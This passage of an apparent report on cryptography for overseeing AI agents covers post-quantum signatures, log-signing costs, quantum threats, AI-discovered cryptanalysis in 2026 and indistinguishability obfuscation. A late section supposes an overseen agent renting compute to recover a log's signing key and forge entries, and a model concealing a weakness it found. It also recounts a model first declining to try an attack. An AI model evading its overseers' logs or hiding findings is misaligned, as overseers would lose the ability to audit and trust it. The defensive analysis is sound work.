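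A company that is unsure about the new scheme can use it alongside an old one. OMB describes a hybrid exchange for TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic. The two sides run an elliptic-curve exchange and an ML-KEM exchange together and derive the connection's keys from both results, so an attacker has to break both. With ML-KEM-768 and the common curve X25519, the hybrid adds little more than a kilobyte in each direction. According to MeriTalk, NIST regards hybrids as a temporary measure because of their cost and complexity.

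### Signing with ML-DSA and SLH-DSA

An ML-DSA public key is again a set of approximate equations, *t* ≈ *As*, where *A* is a public table of coefficients and *s* is a secret list of small numbers. To sign the root of a log, the signer picks a random list *y*, called a mask, and computes *Ay*, rounded to drop the last digits. The signer then hashes the rounded result together with the root to get a challenge *c*, and computes

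*z* = *y* + *cs*

The signature consists mainly of *c* and *z*. The auditor computes *Az* − *ct*. Because *t* is close to *As*, the result is close to *Ay* and, with the help of a few hints in the signature, rounds to the same value as *Ay*. She hashes this rounded value with the root and checks that she gets *c*. A forger without *s* would have to find a suitable list *z* of small numbers, a lattice problem believed to be hard.

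Publishing every *z* would gradually leak the secret. Suppose each number in the mask lies between −100 and 100, and *cs* shifts it by at most 5. A *z* of 104 would show that *cs* added at least 4. The signer therefore discards any result outside −95 to 95 and starts again with a new mask. Every value in that range is equally likely whatever the secret is, so the published values reveal nothing about it. ML-DSA-44, the smallest version, needs about four attempts per signature on average.

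SLH-DSA uses only hashes, not lattices. To sign a yes or no, a signer can pick two random values, publish their hashes, and later reveal the first value for yes or the second for no. Anyone can hash the revealed value and compare the result with the published hash. Signing a 256-bit message hash takes 256 such pairs, and the signer can use them only once, because signing a second message would reveal more of the values and help a forger.

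SLH-DSA replaces the pairs with more compact chains of hashes and arranges a huge number of keys under layers of Merkle trees. The public key contains the root of the top tree. For each message, the signer unpredictably selects one of about 2⁶³ keys at the bottom layer. Each of these keys can safely be used a few times, so the signer doesn't need to record which ones it has used. Older hash-based schemes such as LMS and XMSS do need this record, and restoring a server from a backup could make it reuse a key.

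SLH-DSA is attractive for oversight mainly because it adds almost no new security assumption. It relies on a sound hash function, as an agent's log already does. If someone breaks structured-lattice cryptography, SLH-DSA signatures on the log's roots will still be secure.

### What a million signatures a day would cost

Ed25519 is a popular elliptic-curve scheme with very small signatures. The table compares it with four versions of the new schemes for an agent that takes a million actions a day. The last column assumes that the logging program signs only the root of the log, once a minute, or 1,440 times a day.

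| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signing every action, per day | Signing one root a minute, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | 64 MB | 0.09 MB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 2.4 GB | 3.5 MB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | 3.3 GB | 4.8 MB |
| SLH-DSA-128s (smaller signatures) | 32 | 7,856 | 7.9 GB | 11.3 MB |
| SLH-DSA-128f (faster signing) | 32 | 17,088 | 17.1 GB | 24.6 MB |

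A million log entries of 512 bytes each, the size used in the flight recorder described earlier, take up 512 MB. At a million entries a day, signing each one with ML-DSA-44 would add about 880 GB a year, nearly five times the size of the entries. A company can afford to store that, but small devices and slow radio links may not have the capacity for it. Regenscheid (2026), in a presentation of NIST's work, gave satellite navigation and messages between vehicles as likely problem cases.

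Computing time matters mostly for SLH-DSA. ML-DSA takes roughly a tenth of a millisecond per signature on a desktop processor, so a million signatures take only a couple of minutes. One SLH-DSA-128s signature takes about two million hash computations, or a fifth of a second at ten million hashes a second. A million signatures would take one processor core more than two days. The faster version needs about a twentieth as many hashes, but its signatures are more than twice as long.

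These differences are unimportant if the company signs only the root. To prove a single action, the company supplies the signed root and the 640-byte inclusion proof described earlier, which total 3,060 bytes with ML-DSA-44. It needs to do this only when the auditor asks. However, a new entry has no signature for up to a minute, and the company or an intruder could still change it during that time. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists a draft for April 2026 that would add versions of SLH-DSA for keys that sign only a limited number of messages, which would suit this use well.

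Payment requests still need individual signatures because the payment service has to check each one before paying. But if 200 of the million actions are payments, their ML-DSA-44 signatures take less than half a megabyte.

### Keeping old records credible

In 2040 an auditor may need a log entry from March 2026 that carries an Ed25519 signature. If quantum computers can forge such signatures by then, the signature is good evidence only if she can show that it existed before forgery became possible.

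Renewing the timestamp before anyone can forge the old signatures provides that proof. In 2029, say, the company sends a timestamping authority a hash of the entry, its signature and its original timestamp, and the authority signs that hash and the date with ML-DSA. In 2040 the auditor first checks the new timestamp, which shows that all three existed in 2029, and then checks the old signature and timestamp, which nobody could have forged in 2029. If ML-DSA later looks weak, another authority can add a new timestamp covering all of these records.

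The IETF's 2007 specification *Evidence Record Syntax* sets out this method in detail. It puts many records under one Merkle root so that one new timestamp can cover them all. If only the signature scheme is failing, renewing the old timestamp is enough. If the hash function is failing, somebody has to hash the original records again with a stronger one, because the old hashes no longer tie the timestamp to one version of each record.

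A company could instead re-sign its old records with a new key. This is simpler but gives weaker evidence, since it shows only that the company vouched for the records on the day it re-signed them, and the company could have altered them beforehand. An independent timestamp avoids this weakness if the authority is honest and the timestamp is renewed before the old scheme fails. The company may not know how long it has to renew, because a government that builds a code-breaking machine may keep it secret. If the government could forge Ed25519 signatures from 2031 and the company renewed its timestamps in 2032, the renewed records could include a forgery.

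An auditor who kept her own copy of the 2026 root avoids the problem, because she can compare hashes without relying on any signature. Publishing the root widely has the same effect. Starting in 1995, the company that Haber and Stornetta founded printed hashes of its timestamping records in *The New York Times*.

For new records, the company can sign each root with both an old and a new scheme. OMB stresses that the verifier must check both signatures. If a payment service accepts either an Ed25519 signature or an ML-DSA signature, an attacker with a quantum computer can forge the Ed25519 one.

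### How close the machines are

Nobody has built a quantum computer that can break these schemes. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts current hardware at roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so engineers combine many of them into each reliable "logical" qubit. The largest demonstration the paper lists had 96 logical qubits, while an attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve would need about 1,200 logical qubits.

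Estimates of the quantum hardware needed to break current public-key cryptography have fallen quickly. For RSA-2048, Żarski and colleagues cite an older estimate of about 20 million physical qubits and a 2025 estimate, by Craig Gidney, of fewer than a million running for less than a week. Elliptic curves are easier targets because their keys are shorter. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates that fewer than half a million superconducting qubits could break a 256-bit curve in minutes. Its authors withheld their circuits and published a zero-knowledge proof that the circuits had the claimed properties. Three months later, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits* openly described circuits that need similar resources.

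Other hardware designs might need far fewer qubits, but they depend on less proven technology. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) analyzes configurations with about 19,000 to 26,000 qubits for a 256-bit curve and 67,000 to 102,000 for RSA-2048. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) estimate 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days for RSA-2048, and about 30,000 qubits and one hour for the 256-bit curve. Cat qubits are a superconducting design that strongly suppresses one of the two main kinds of error. The estimate assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years without that error, far longer than anyone has measured. Most of the team work at Alice & Bob, a company that develops cat qubits, so an independent check would be useful.

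These papers reduce the size of the machine required, but they don't show that anyone can build it, so forecasts of its arrival vary. The National Law Review reports that Google and some others in the industry think it could come as early as 2029, while many experts expect it in the 2030s.

### Deadlines and progress

The US government has set deadlines although the forecasts still disagree. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), Executive Order 14412 of 22 June, requires the most important civilian federal systems to use post-quantum methods for setting up keys by 31 December 2030 and for digital signatures by 31 December 2031. OMB's memorandum, issued two days later, also gives priority to other highly sensitive systems and sets a goal of finishing the wider migration by 2035.

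NIST published the final version of its transition report, IR 8547, on 27 October 2026. NIST will deprecate quantum-vulnerable public-key schemes after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* explains that organisations may still use a deprecated scheme if they assess and accept the risk, but may not use a disallowed one for the stated purpose. The affected schemes include EdDSA, the family to which Ed25519 belongs, according to Cybersecurity360's *Crittografia post-quantistica* (2026).

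None of this directly binds a private company that runs a purchasing agent, but the National Law Review expects the requirements to reach many companies through contracts. The order calls for a proposed rule that would require certain federal contractors to comply with NIST's standards by the end of 2030, a year before the government's own deadline for signatures.

Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft plan to move faster and aim to complete their migration by 2029, according to Infosecurity Magazine, although one consultant it interviewed thinks several large organisations are doing more "quantum signalling" than real work. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up, citing recent mathematical advances.

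Post-quantum encryption is much more widely used than post-quantum signatures. Cloudflare says 73 percent of the human traffic on its network already uses post-quantum encryption, according to The Korea Times. The figure excludes automated traffic, which would include most requests from AI agents. Żarski and colleagues conclude that organisations can change their key exchange now at little cost, but that authentication is still difficult to change. New signatures need support from certificates, security chips and every program that checks them, and past changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years.

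Many organisations don't yet know where they use the old schemes. According to MeriTalk, the Government Accountability Office checked whether 24 US federal agencies had listed their vulnerable systems, estimated the cost of replacing them and tested the new schemes. None had fully done all three. The example company's list would have to include the agent's payment keys, the log's signing key, the witnesses, the timestamping authority and the chips in its servers. Other organisations control several of these.

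## Can the mathematics be trusted when AI systems are finding new attacks?

Post-quantum schemes replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, and rely on newer mathematical problems, mostly about structured lattices. Confidence that these problems are hard comes from years of failed attempts to solve them. Until recently, a fairly small group of specialists made those attempts, but in 2026 AI models began making them too. None of the attacks published so far breaks a scheme in wide use. But one led the designers of a proposed standard to withdraw it, and another made Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, less confident in ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

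### HAWK and seven-round AES

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced two attacks found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. The more serious attack was on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that had survived two rounds of expert review in NIST's search for additional signature standards.

HAWK relies on a different lattice problem from ML-DSA. The attacker sees a disguised copy of a well-known lattice and has to work out how the owner rotated it. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry, a way of moving the lattice onto itself. Mythos found a usable one. The resulting attack roughly halves HAWK's bits of security. For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, about 67 million times less.

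Larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would restore the lost strength. But doing so would reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. HAWK's designers reviewed the attack and withdrew the scheme, according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026).

Anyone can check the HAWK attack, because Anthropic published code that recovers keys from a weakened version of HAWK in a few hours. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green finds it worrying that the attack needed no new mathematics and only applied known tools more thoroughly than people had. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in lattice cryptography.

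The other attack was on a weakened form of AES. AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten rounds, and cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. In the best earlier attack of this type on seven rounds, one stage tried 256 values and looked each one up in a huge table. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values, so one lookup is enough. Combined with other changes, some of which sped up the attack and some of which slowed it down, this made the attack 200 to 800 times faster.

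The faster attack still takes about 2⁸⁹ operations, and the victim must first encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks that the attacker chooses, all under one key. At a billion blocks a second, the encryption alone would take more than a quadrillion years. Green calls the result a modest improvement on work from 2013 and doubts that the whole speed-up would appear in practice, since nobody can run the attack. Mythos found the attack in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct.

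Anthropic also reported an attack that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer and breaks 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best published attack had needed 2⁸⁶ steps. Anthropic reported gains of less than tenfold against two hash functions: SHA-1, which is already obsolete, and Poseidon, which many zero-knowledge proof systems use.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

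On 26 October, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about a puzzle called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle has *n* variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions on three variables at a time, such as "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true". The task is to decide whether any setting of the variables meets every condition. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts.

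The hypothesis states that the time needed for the hardest puzzles grows at least as fast as 2^(δ*n*), for some fixed number δ greater than zero. A method that took 2^(*n*/3) steps would be much faster than trying everything, but it would be compatible with the hypothesis, because δ could be 1/3 or less. A method that took 2^(*n*/log₂ *n*) steps would refute it, because the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n*. With 1,024 variables, the first method would take about 2³⁴¹ steps and the second about 2¹⁰². (Both formulas are illustrations, not OpenAI's result.)

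According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, which relays a report by The Verge, OpenAI's algorithm takes subexponential time to count exactly how many settings work. It doesn't settle whether P equals NP, which would require either a polynomial-time method for such puzzles or a proof that none exists.

OpenAI's model found the proof on 16 October, and the company checked it the next day in the proof-checking language Lean. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said its own model had reached an almost identical proof, also on 16 October. Anthropic had also checked its proof in Lean.

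A Lean check is strong evidence because the program tests every step and rejects any that doesn't follow. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that Lean needs even the trivial steps that a proof written for people would skip. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For this proof, the statement has to define 3-SAT and a way of counting an algorithm's steps, and a mistake in either definition could produce a valid proof of a less interesting statement. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than its paper does, but one still strong enough to refute the hypothesis.

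Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the Exponential Time Hypothesis, are leading an outside review with Ryan Williams of MIT. They wrote that their involvement should not count as certification and asked OpenAI for all its raw data, which the company agreed to publish (Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*). Geekweek reported that no human had read all of the material when the results came out. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, relaying WIRED, also described the proofs as awaiting independent verification. The refutation is probably correct, but the human review has not confirmed it.

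Refuting the hypothesis has little direct effect on encryption. An attacker could write the search for an AES key as a 3-SAT puzzle, but the puzzle would have thousands of variables, and a slightly subexponential method could easily take longer than trying all 2¹²⁸ keys. The hypothesis also concerns only the hardest puzzles, whereas a cipher needs randomly chosen keys to be hard to find. The refutation matters more as a warning, because researchers had relied on the hypothesis in more than 800 papers, by Anthropic's count.

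### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

Anthropic published four papers on lattices on 30 November. The main one describes a quantum algorithm for some of the structured-lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, including versions of LWE. The algorithm is far faster than any earlier method when the problems are very large.

A structured lattice of this type groups its numbers into blocks of *n*. A program multiplies these blocks as polynomials with *n* coefficients, replacing *x*ⁿ with −1. The rank, *k*, is roughly the number of blocks in the secret. ML-KEM-768, for example, has *n* = 256 and *k* = 3, which gives 768 unknowns. According to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, the most practical attacks essentially ignore this structure, whereas Anthropic's algorithm exploits it.

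The main outside check so far is the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group gives the running time as *n*^(poly(*k*) log *n*), where poly(*k*) is a polynomial in the rank, omitting less important factors. For a fixed rank, this is *n*^(O(log *n*)), where O(log *n*) means at most a constant times log *n*. This "quasi-polynomial" time is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential time for large enough *n*.

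This is an asymptotic result, meaning it describes how the number of steps an attack takes grows as *n* increases, and it may have no bearing on the sizes in use. Suppose an old attack takes 2^(*n*/2) steps and a new one takes *n*^(16 log₂ *n*), where the 16 is arbitrary.

| Block size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁰⁴ |
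| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ |

In this example the new attack is hopeless at *n* = 256 and wins easily at *n* = 65,536. The designers of ML-KEM and ML-DSA kept *n* at 256 so that the same fast multiplication code would work at every security level, and they raise security by adding blocks. The three versions of ML-KEM have ranks (*k*) of 2, 3 and 4. Raising the rank makes Anthropic's algorithm slower because *k* appears in the exponent. FN-DSA, a related signature scheme that NIST is standardising, instead raises *n* from 512 to 1,024, but Ryan notes that both values are far too small for the attack.

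The Cryptography Incident Review Group tried to estimate how much computation the new attack would need against ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions. Even on assumptions that favour the attacker, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few. The group calls the scale of the attack "galactic". Known attacks on ML-KEM-512 take very roughly as much computation as searching for a 128-bit AES key, so the new one needs at least 2⁸⁰⁰ times as much. Anthropic tried to extend its method into a practical threat and failed.

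Ryan told the Wall Street Journal that such findings are hard to verify because the machines needed to test them don't exist, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Nobody can run this attack on a weakened lattice, as they could with HAWK. But Anthropic published Lean versions of the main claims, as Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports, and several members of the review group had the papers two weeks before publication.

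The review group expects the attack to improve soon but doesn't know whether any improvement would make ML-KEM or ML-DSA easier to break. That matters more to users than how much computation the attack takes now. The group also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These run on ordinary computers in slightly subexponential time, but the group doesn't say how much computation they would take at practical sizes.

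The results for unstructured lattices were more reassuring. Anthropic found no faster attack on the mainstream schemes that use them, with or without a quantum computer, and its other three papers strengthened the theory that supports their security. The review group calls this "meaningful evidence" that such schemes can resist quantum attacks. However, these schemes need much larger keys.

### The warnings of 2 December

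Two days after Anthropic's release, the US government issued two statements that differed in tone. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some systems in current use, and told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In the other, issued jointly with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the NSA said that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes both statements.

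The statements are compatible because a weakness that is years from practical use can still justify replacing equipment that will stay in service for a decade. But they left unclear what the AI companies had found. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the joint statement names no affected system, technical requirement or timetable.

A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one in Anthropic's lattice papers, but would not say which companies had made it (Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, confirmed that his company had been "briefed on something" and called it a big deal. He said people should assume that RSA and elliptic curves are at risk. The cryptography researcher Nadim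 Kobeissi replied that any claim that somebody has broken 256-bit curves is still only a hypothesis (Cybernews' *No longer a drill*).

The NSA's guidance provides some indirect evidence. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA left the lattice standards unchanged and told operators to remove several unapproved methods, some of them common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. It didn't say that anyone had broken or weakened those methods. It also suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change. The NSA would be unlikely to suggest this if it believed that an attacker could already break RSA at every key size, though it might know of a weakness in shorter keys. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts see no evidence that AI has broken modern encryption, but still advise businesses to move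 quickly.

### Complaints about the release

The lattice papers caused alarm before anyone could read them. On Friday 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a breakthrough in code-breaking theory was coming but would not endanger systems in use. On Sunday Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the review group's new website, and speculation spread. Weis then said that the group was independent of Anthropic and that his post was not an announcement. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that some experts told CNN the lack of information had caused needless panic online and in boardrooms.

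Kobeissi, who had an advance copy, considered the research very significant but asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle", and felt he had been left to reassure cryptocurrency owners himself. Anthropic had sent drafts to outside cryptographers and the government, which the review group welcomed. Kobeissi's complaint is mostly about the three days of rumours, which Anthropic might have prevented with a short early notice that deployed systems were safe. Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure company, dismissed the papers as "a complete nothingburger" (The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026)). He is right that no system became unsafe that day, but the result changed what cryptographers believe about structured lattices at large sizes.

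OpenAI drew a different objection in October, when it chose the experts who would review its proof. A mathematical advisory panel that OpenAI had created recommended against giving selected people early access, because this creates unequal opportunities and lets a company benefit from the reviewers' reputation. The panel preferred immediate publication with a Lean proof and funding for experts to study it. That works for pure mathematics, but immediately publishing a practical attack on a payment system would help thieves.

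### The evidence for each assumption

The table gives the state of the public evidence in early December 2026.

| Assumption family | Use in oversight | Current evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | Log chains, Merkle trees, SLH-DSA signatures | Anthropic reports small gains against SHA-1 and Poseidon, and none against SHA-256 |
| Symmetric ciphers | Encrypting logs and traffic | A faster but impractical attack on 7 of AES-128's 10 rounds; the full cipher is unaffected |
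| Elliptic curves | Ed25519 signatures, most older key exchanges | A large quantum computer would break them; the undisclosed findings may concern them, but nobody has published a practical attack for ordinary computers |
| Structured lattices | ML-KEM and ML-DSA | A quantum algorithm that is faster at huge sizes and useless at current ones; reviewers expect improvements |
| Unstructured lattices | FrodoKEM, as a larger alternative to ML-KEM | No faster attack found, and new theoretical support |

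Green offers an explanation for why hashes and ciphers have held up best. Designers deliberately make symmetric ciphers messy and hard to untangle, and they build hash functions in much the same way. Public-key schemes need a neat mathematical object that is easy to compute in one direction but that only the key holder can reverse, and this structure gives attackers more to work with. Only a handful of such objects are known, and too few people have studied them to rule out better attacks.

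### Hybrids and crypto-agility

The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends continuing the move to post-quantum schemes. Waiting would leave people with RSA and elliptic curves, which need far fewer quantum operations to break. The group also advises users to pick the highest security level they can support, to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and to design systems so that any one scheme is easy to replace, a property known as crypto-agility.

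Using the highest security level adds little data to a key exchange. Moving from ML-KEM-768 to ML-KEM-1024 raises the total from 2,272 bytes to 3,136. It also raises the rank from 3 to 4, which makes Anthropic's algorithm slower.

The usual hybrid pairs ML-KEM-768 with the elliptic-curve scheme X25519, which adds less than 3 percent to the traffic, according to figures in Patton and Schwabe's *Prepping for post-quantum* (2025). X25519 protects the connection if somebody finds a way to break ML-KEM on an ordinary computer. But it doesn't help against a better version of Anthropic's algorithm, because a quantum computer large enough to run that would also break X25519. Protecting against such an attack requires a second post-quantum scheme with a different mathematical basis, such as FrodoKEM, whose public key alone takes more than 15 kilobytes.

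For the supply-ordering agent's log, the company could sign each root with both ML-DSA-44 and SLH-DSA-128s. The two signatures total 10,276 bytes, or less than 15 MB a day at one root a minute. A forger would have to break both a structured lattice and a hash function. However, the company would have to maintain two signing programs, and a bug in either could stop the log, because the auditor must reject a root unless both signatures are valid.

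Crypto-agility requires preparation before anything breaks. Each signed root should include the name of its signature scheme, and the signature should cover that name so that nobody can relabel the root. The auditor also needs a list of accepted schemes, with an end date for each. If the company controls the list, it can restore a broken scheme and forge entries. If an attacker can make both ends of a connection use the weakest scheme they share, the stronger ones offer no protection. Agility therefore adds code, settings and people to the trusted computing base.

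Ryan advises users of the lattice standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a rushed replacement is more likely to expose data than Anthropic's algorithm is. NIST had not commented as of 1 December, and Ryan expected a full answer to take weeks or months.

### When the overseen system can do the mathematics

A company that uses cryptography to restrain an AI agent assumes, as the proof in *Governable AI* does, that the agent can't break the cryptography. This assumption was easier to accept when no AI system could do original cryptanalysis. According to Anthropic, its models took only a year to go from failing on the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed.

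An agent that discovers an attack still has to carry it out. It could not use the seven-round AES attack, which needs 2¹⁰⁵ encrypted blocks, or the lattice algorithm, which needs an impossibly large quantum computer. The attack on weakened HAWK is more worrying because it runs in a few hours on ordinary hardware, which an agent allowed to spend 1,000 dollars a day could rent. If a log relied on a similarly weak scheme, the agent could recover the signing key and forge entries without access to the machine that holds the key.

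AI developers may also be the first to know about a weakness. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June and the public in late July, and the findings behind the December warning are still secret. This secrecy gives defenders time to repair their systems, but a developer under audit may know for months that a signature scheme is weak while its auditor still relies on it. Prompt disclosure to at least one independent body would reduce the developer's advantage.

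A failed search by an AI model is also hard to interpret. In the first runs on AES, Claude responded that the cipher was too well studied to yield anything new. A researcher complained that the models weren't trying, and in later runs the same model found the improved attack. Anyone who had stopped after the first runs would have overestimated the cipher's security margin. Part of the evidence that unstructured lattices are secure is Anthropic's failure to find an attack. A model with aims of its own might also conceal a weakness, although nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that this happened. The review group asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent. Such reports would make failed searches easier to judge.

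The reviewers at the Cryptography Incident Review Group also used AI models to help optimise the lattice attack and estimate the computing resources it would need. Lean reduces the need to trust a model, because its checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it. Lean can confirm that an attack works or that a reduction holds, but it can't rule out a better attack, because nobody has a proof that none exists for any of these schemes.

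Overseers can limit the problem by using hashes wherever they are enough, as in log roots and SLH-DSA signatures. But as far as anyone knows, hashes alone can't provide public-key encryption. Tools that compute on encrypted data or hide a program's workings need still more mathematical structure, and many of them use lattices. After Anthropic's release, Vitalik Buterin urged researchers to find other foundations for such tools, "at least as a backup".

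## What does indistinguishability obfuscation guarantee?

Obfuscation scrambles a program so that anyone can run it but nobody can work out what happens inside. In the running example, the company could give its agent a scrambled program that contains a payment key and approves any single payment of up to $1,000. The agent could run the program any number of times, but it could not extract the key and approve a larger payment.

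Software companies have shuffled the logic of their programs for decades, often to stop users from modifying games. *Obfuscation* (Buterin, 2026) compares this to the Caesar cipher because attackers regularly undo the shuffling. Cryptographers want a method with a security proof.

Even perfect obfuscation would not enforce the agent's daily cap. Buterin points out that anyone can copy an obfuscated program, so it can't reliably keep a running total. The agent could start a fresh copy for every payment, each with the total at zero. A limit on single payments needs no memory, so the examples below use one.

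### Virtual black-box obfuscation

The ideal would be virtual black-box obfuscation. An attacker who has the obfuscated code could then learn only what they could have learned by choosing inputs and seeing the program's outputs.

Block (2026), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, a set of university lecture slides, states this formally. For every efficient attacker *A* there must be an efficient simulator *S*, which never sees the code of the program *P* and can only ask for its outputs, such that

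| Pr[*A*(Obf(*P*)) = 1] − Pr[*S*ᴾ = 1] | ≤ negl(*λ*)

Here *λ* is the security parameter, which sets the strength of the scheme, and negl(*λ*) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/*λ*, 1/*λ*² and every other inverse power of *λ*. If this held for the payment program, the key would be safe as long as nobody could deduce it from the program's approvals.

In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs. Their proof uses a program designed to reveal a secret when it receives its own code. Block's version starts with three random strings, *α*, *β* and *γ*, and defines a program *P* that takes any string *x* as input:

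*P*(*x*) = *β* if *x* is *α*

*P*(*x*) = *γ* if *x*, run as a program on the input *α*, outputs *β*

*P*(*x*) = "error" otherwise

Somebody who can only send inputs to *P* will almost certainly never see *γ*, because they would have to guess *α* or guess a program that happens to turn *α* into *β*. If each string has 128 bits, the probability that at least one of 2⁴⁰ attempts succeeds is at most 2⁻⁸⁷.

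Anyone with a scrambled copy *Q* of *P* can run *Q* on its own code. *Q* computes the same function as *P*, so *Q* turns *α* into *β*. The code of *Q* is therefore an input of the second type, and the output is *γ*. The attack works for any method of scrambling, because it relies only on *Q* working correctly.

Cryptographers usually describe programs as circuits, which are networks of logic gates with a fixed number of input bits. A circuit can't take its own description as input because the description is too long. Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, gets around this limit. The circuit now also contains an encryption key pair. It returns an encrypted copy of *α* when the input is 0, returns *β* when the input is *α*, and returns *γ* when the input is any encrypted copy of *β*. The attacker obtains the encrypted *α* and, without decrypting it, runs the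 scrambled circuit on it gate by gate. The result is an encrypted *β*, which the attacker feeds back into the circuit to get *γ*.

These programs are contrived, and the theorem does not rule out hiding some useful programs. A password check, for example, can store a hash in place of the password. But a general-purpose obfuscator needs a weaker definition of security.

### The definition of iO

Barak and colleagues proposed indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) in the same paper. It has two requirements. The first is correctness: the scrambled circuit must give the right output on every input. *Trapdoor Functions with Secure Key Leasing and Copy Protection* (2026) requires this with probability 1 and demands security even against attackers with quantum computers. The security requirement covers any two circuits *C*₀ and *C*₁ that have the same size and give the same output on every input.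 For every efficient test *D*,

| Pr[*D*(iO(*C*₀)) = 1] − Pr[*D*(iO(*C*₁)) = 1] | ≤ negl(*λ*)

One program computes (*x* + 1)² and another computes *x*² + 2*x* + 1. They give the same output for every input, such as 36 when *x* is 5. The first needs fewer operations, so its author pads it with operations that do nothing to make the two programs the same size. Someone who receives an obfuscated copy of one of them then can't tell which formula the author used.

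This looks like a weak guarantee. Anyone can discover that the function is (*x* + 1)² by trying three inputs, and how the author wrote it hardly matters. The definition doesn't mention secrets, and a program that prints its own key will still print it after obfuscation.

The definition of iO requires so little that an obfuscator could meet it by searching through all programs in order of length and returning the first one that computes the right function. Two programs that compute the same function would give exactly the same result, so no test could distinguish their obfuscated versions. This search is impractically slow, but it would become fast if P equalled NP. *Lower Bounds on Assumptions behind Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Mahmoody, Mohammed and colleagues, 2016) notes that iO would then exist without any hardness assumption, but almost all other cryptography would fail. So iO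 can't hide a key by itself, and every use of it to protect a secret also assumes that some other problem is hard.

In 2007 Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed why iO deserves the name "best-possible" obfuscation. Suppose another obfuscator *R* hides a program *P* very well. *R*(*P*) computes the same function as *P*, so if *P* is first padded to the length of *R*(*P*), nobody can distinguish iO(*P*) from iO(*R*(*P*)). Anyone who has *R*(*P*) can run iO on it, so iO(*R*(*P*)) reveals nothing that *R*(*P*) doesn't, and therefore neither does iO(*P*).

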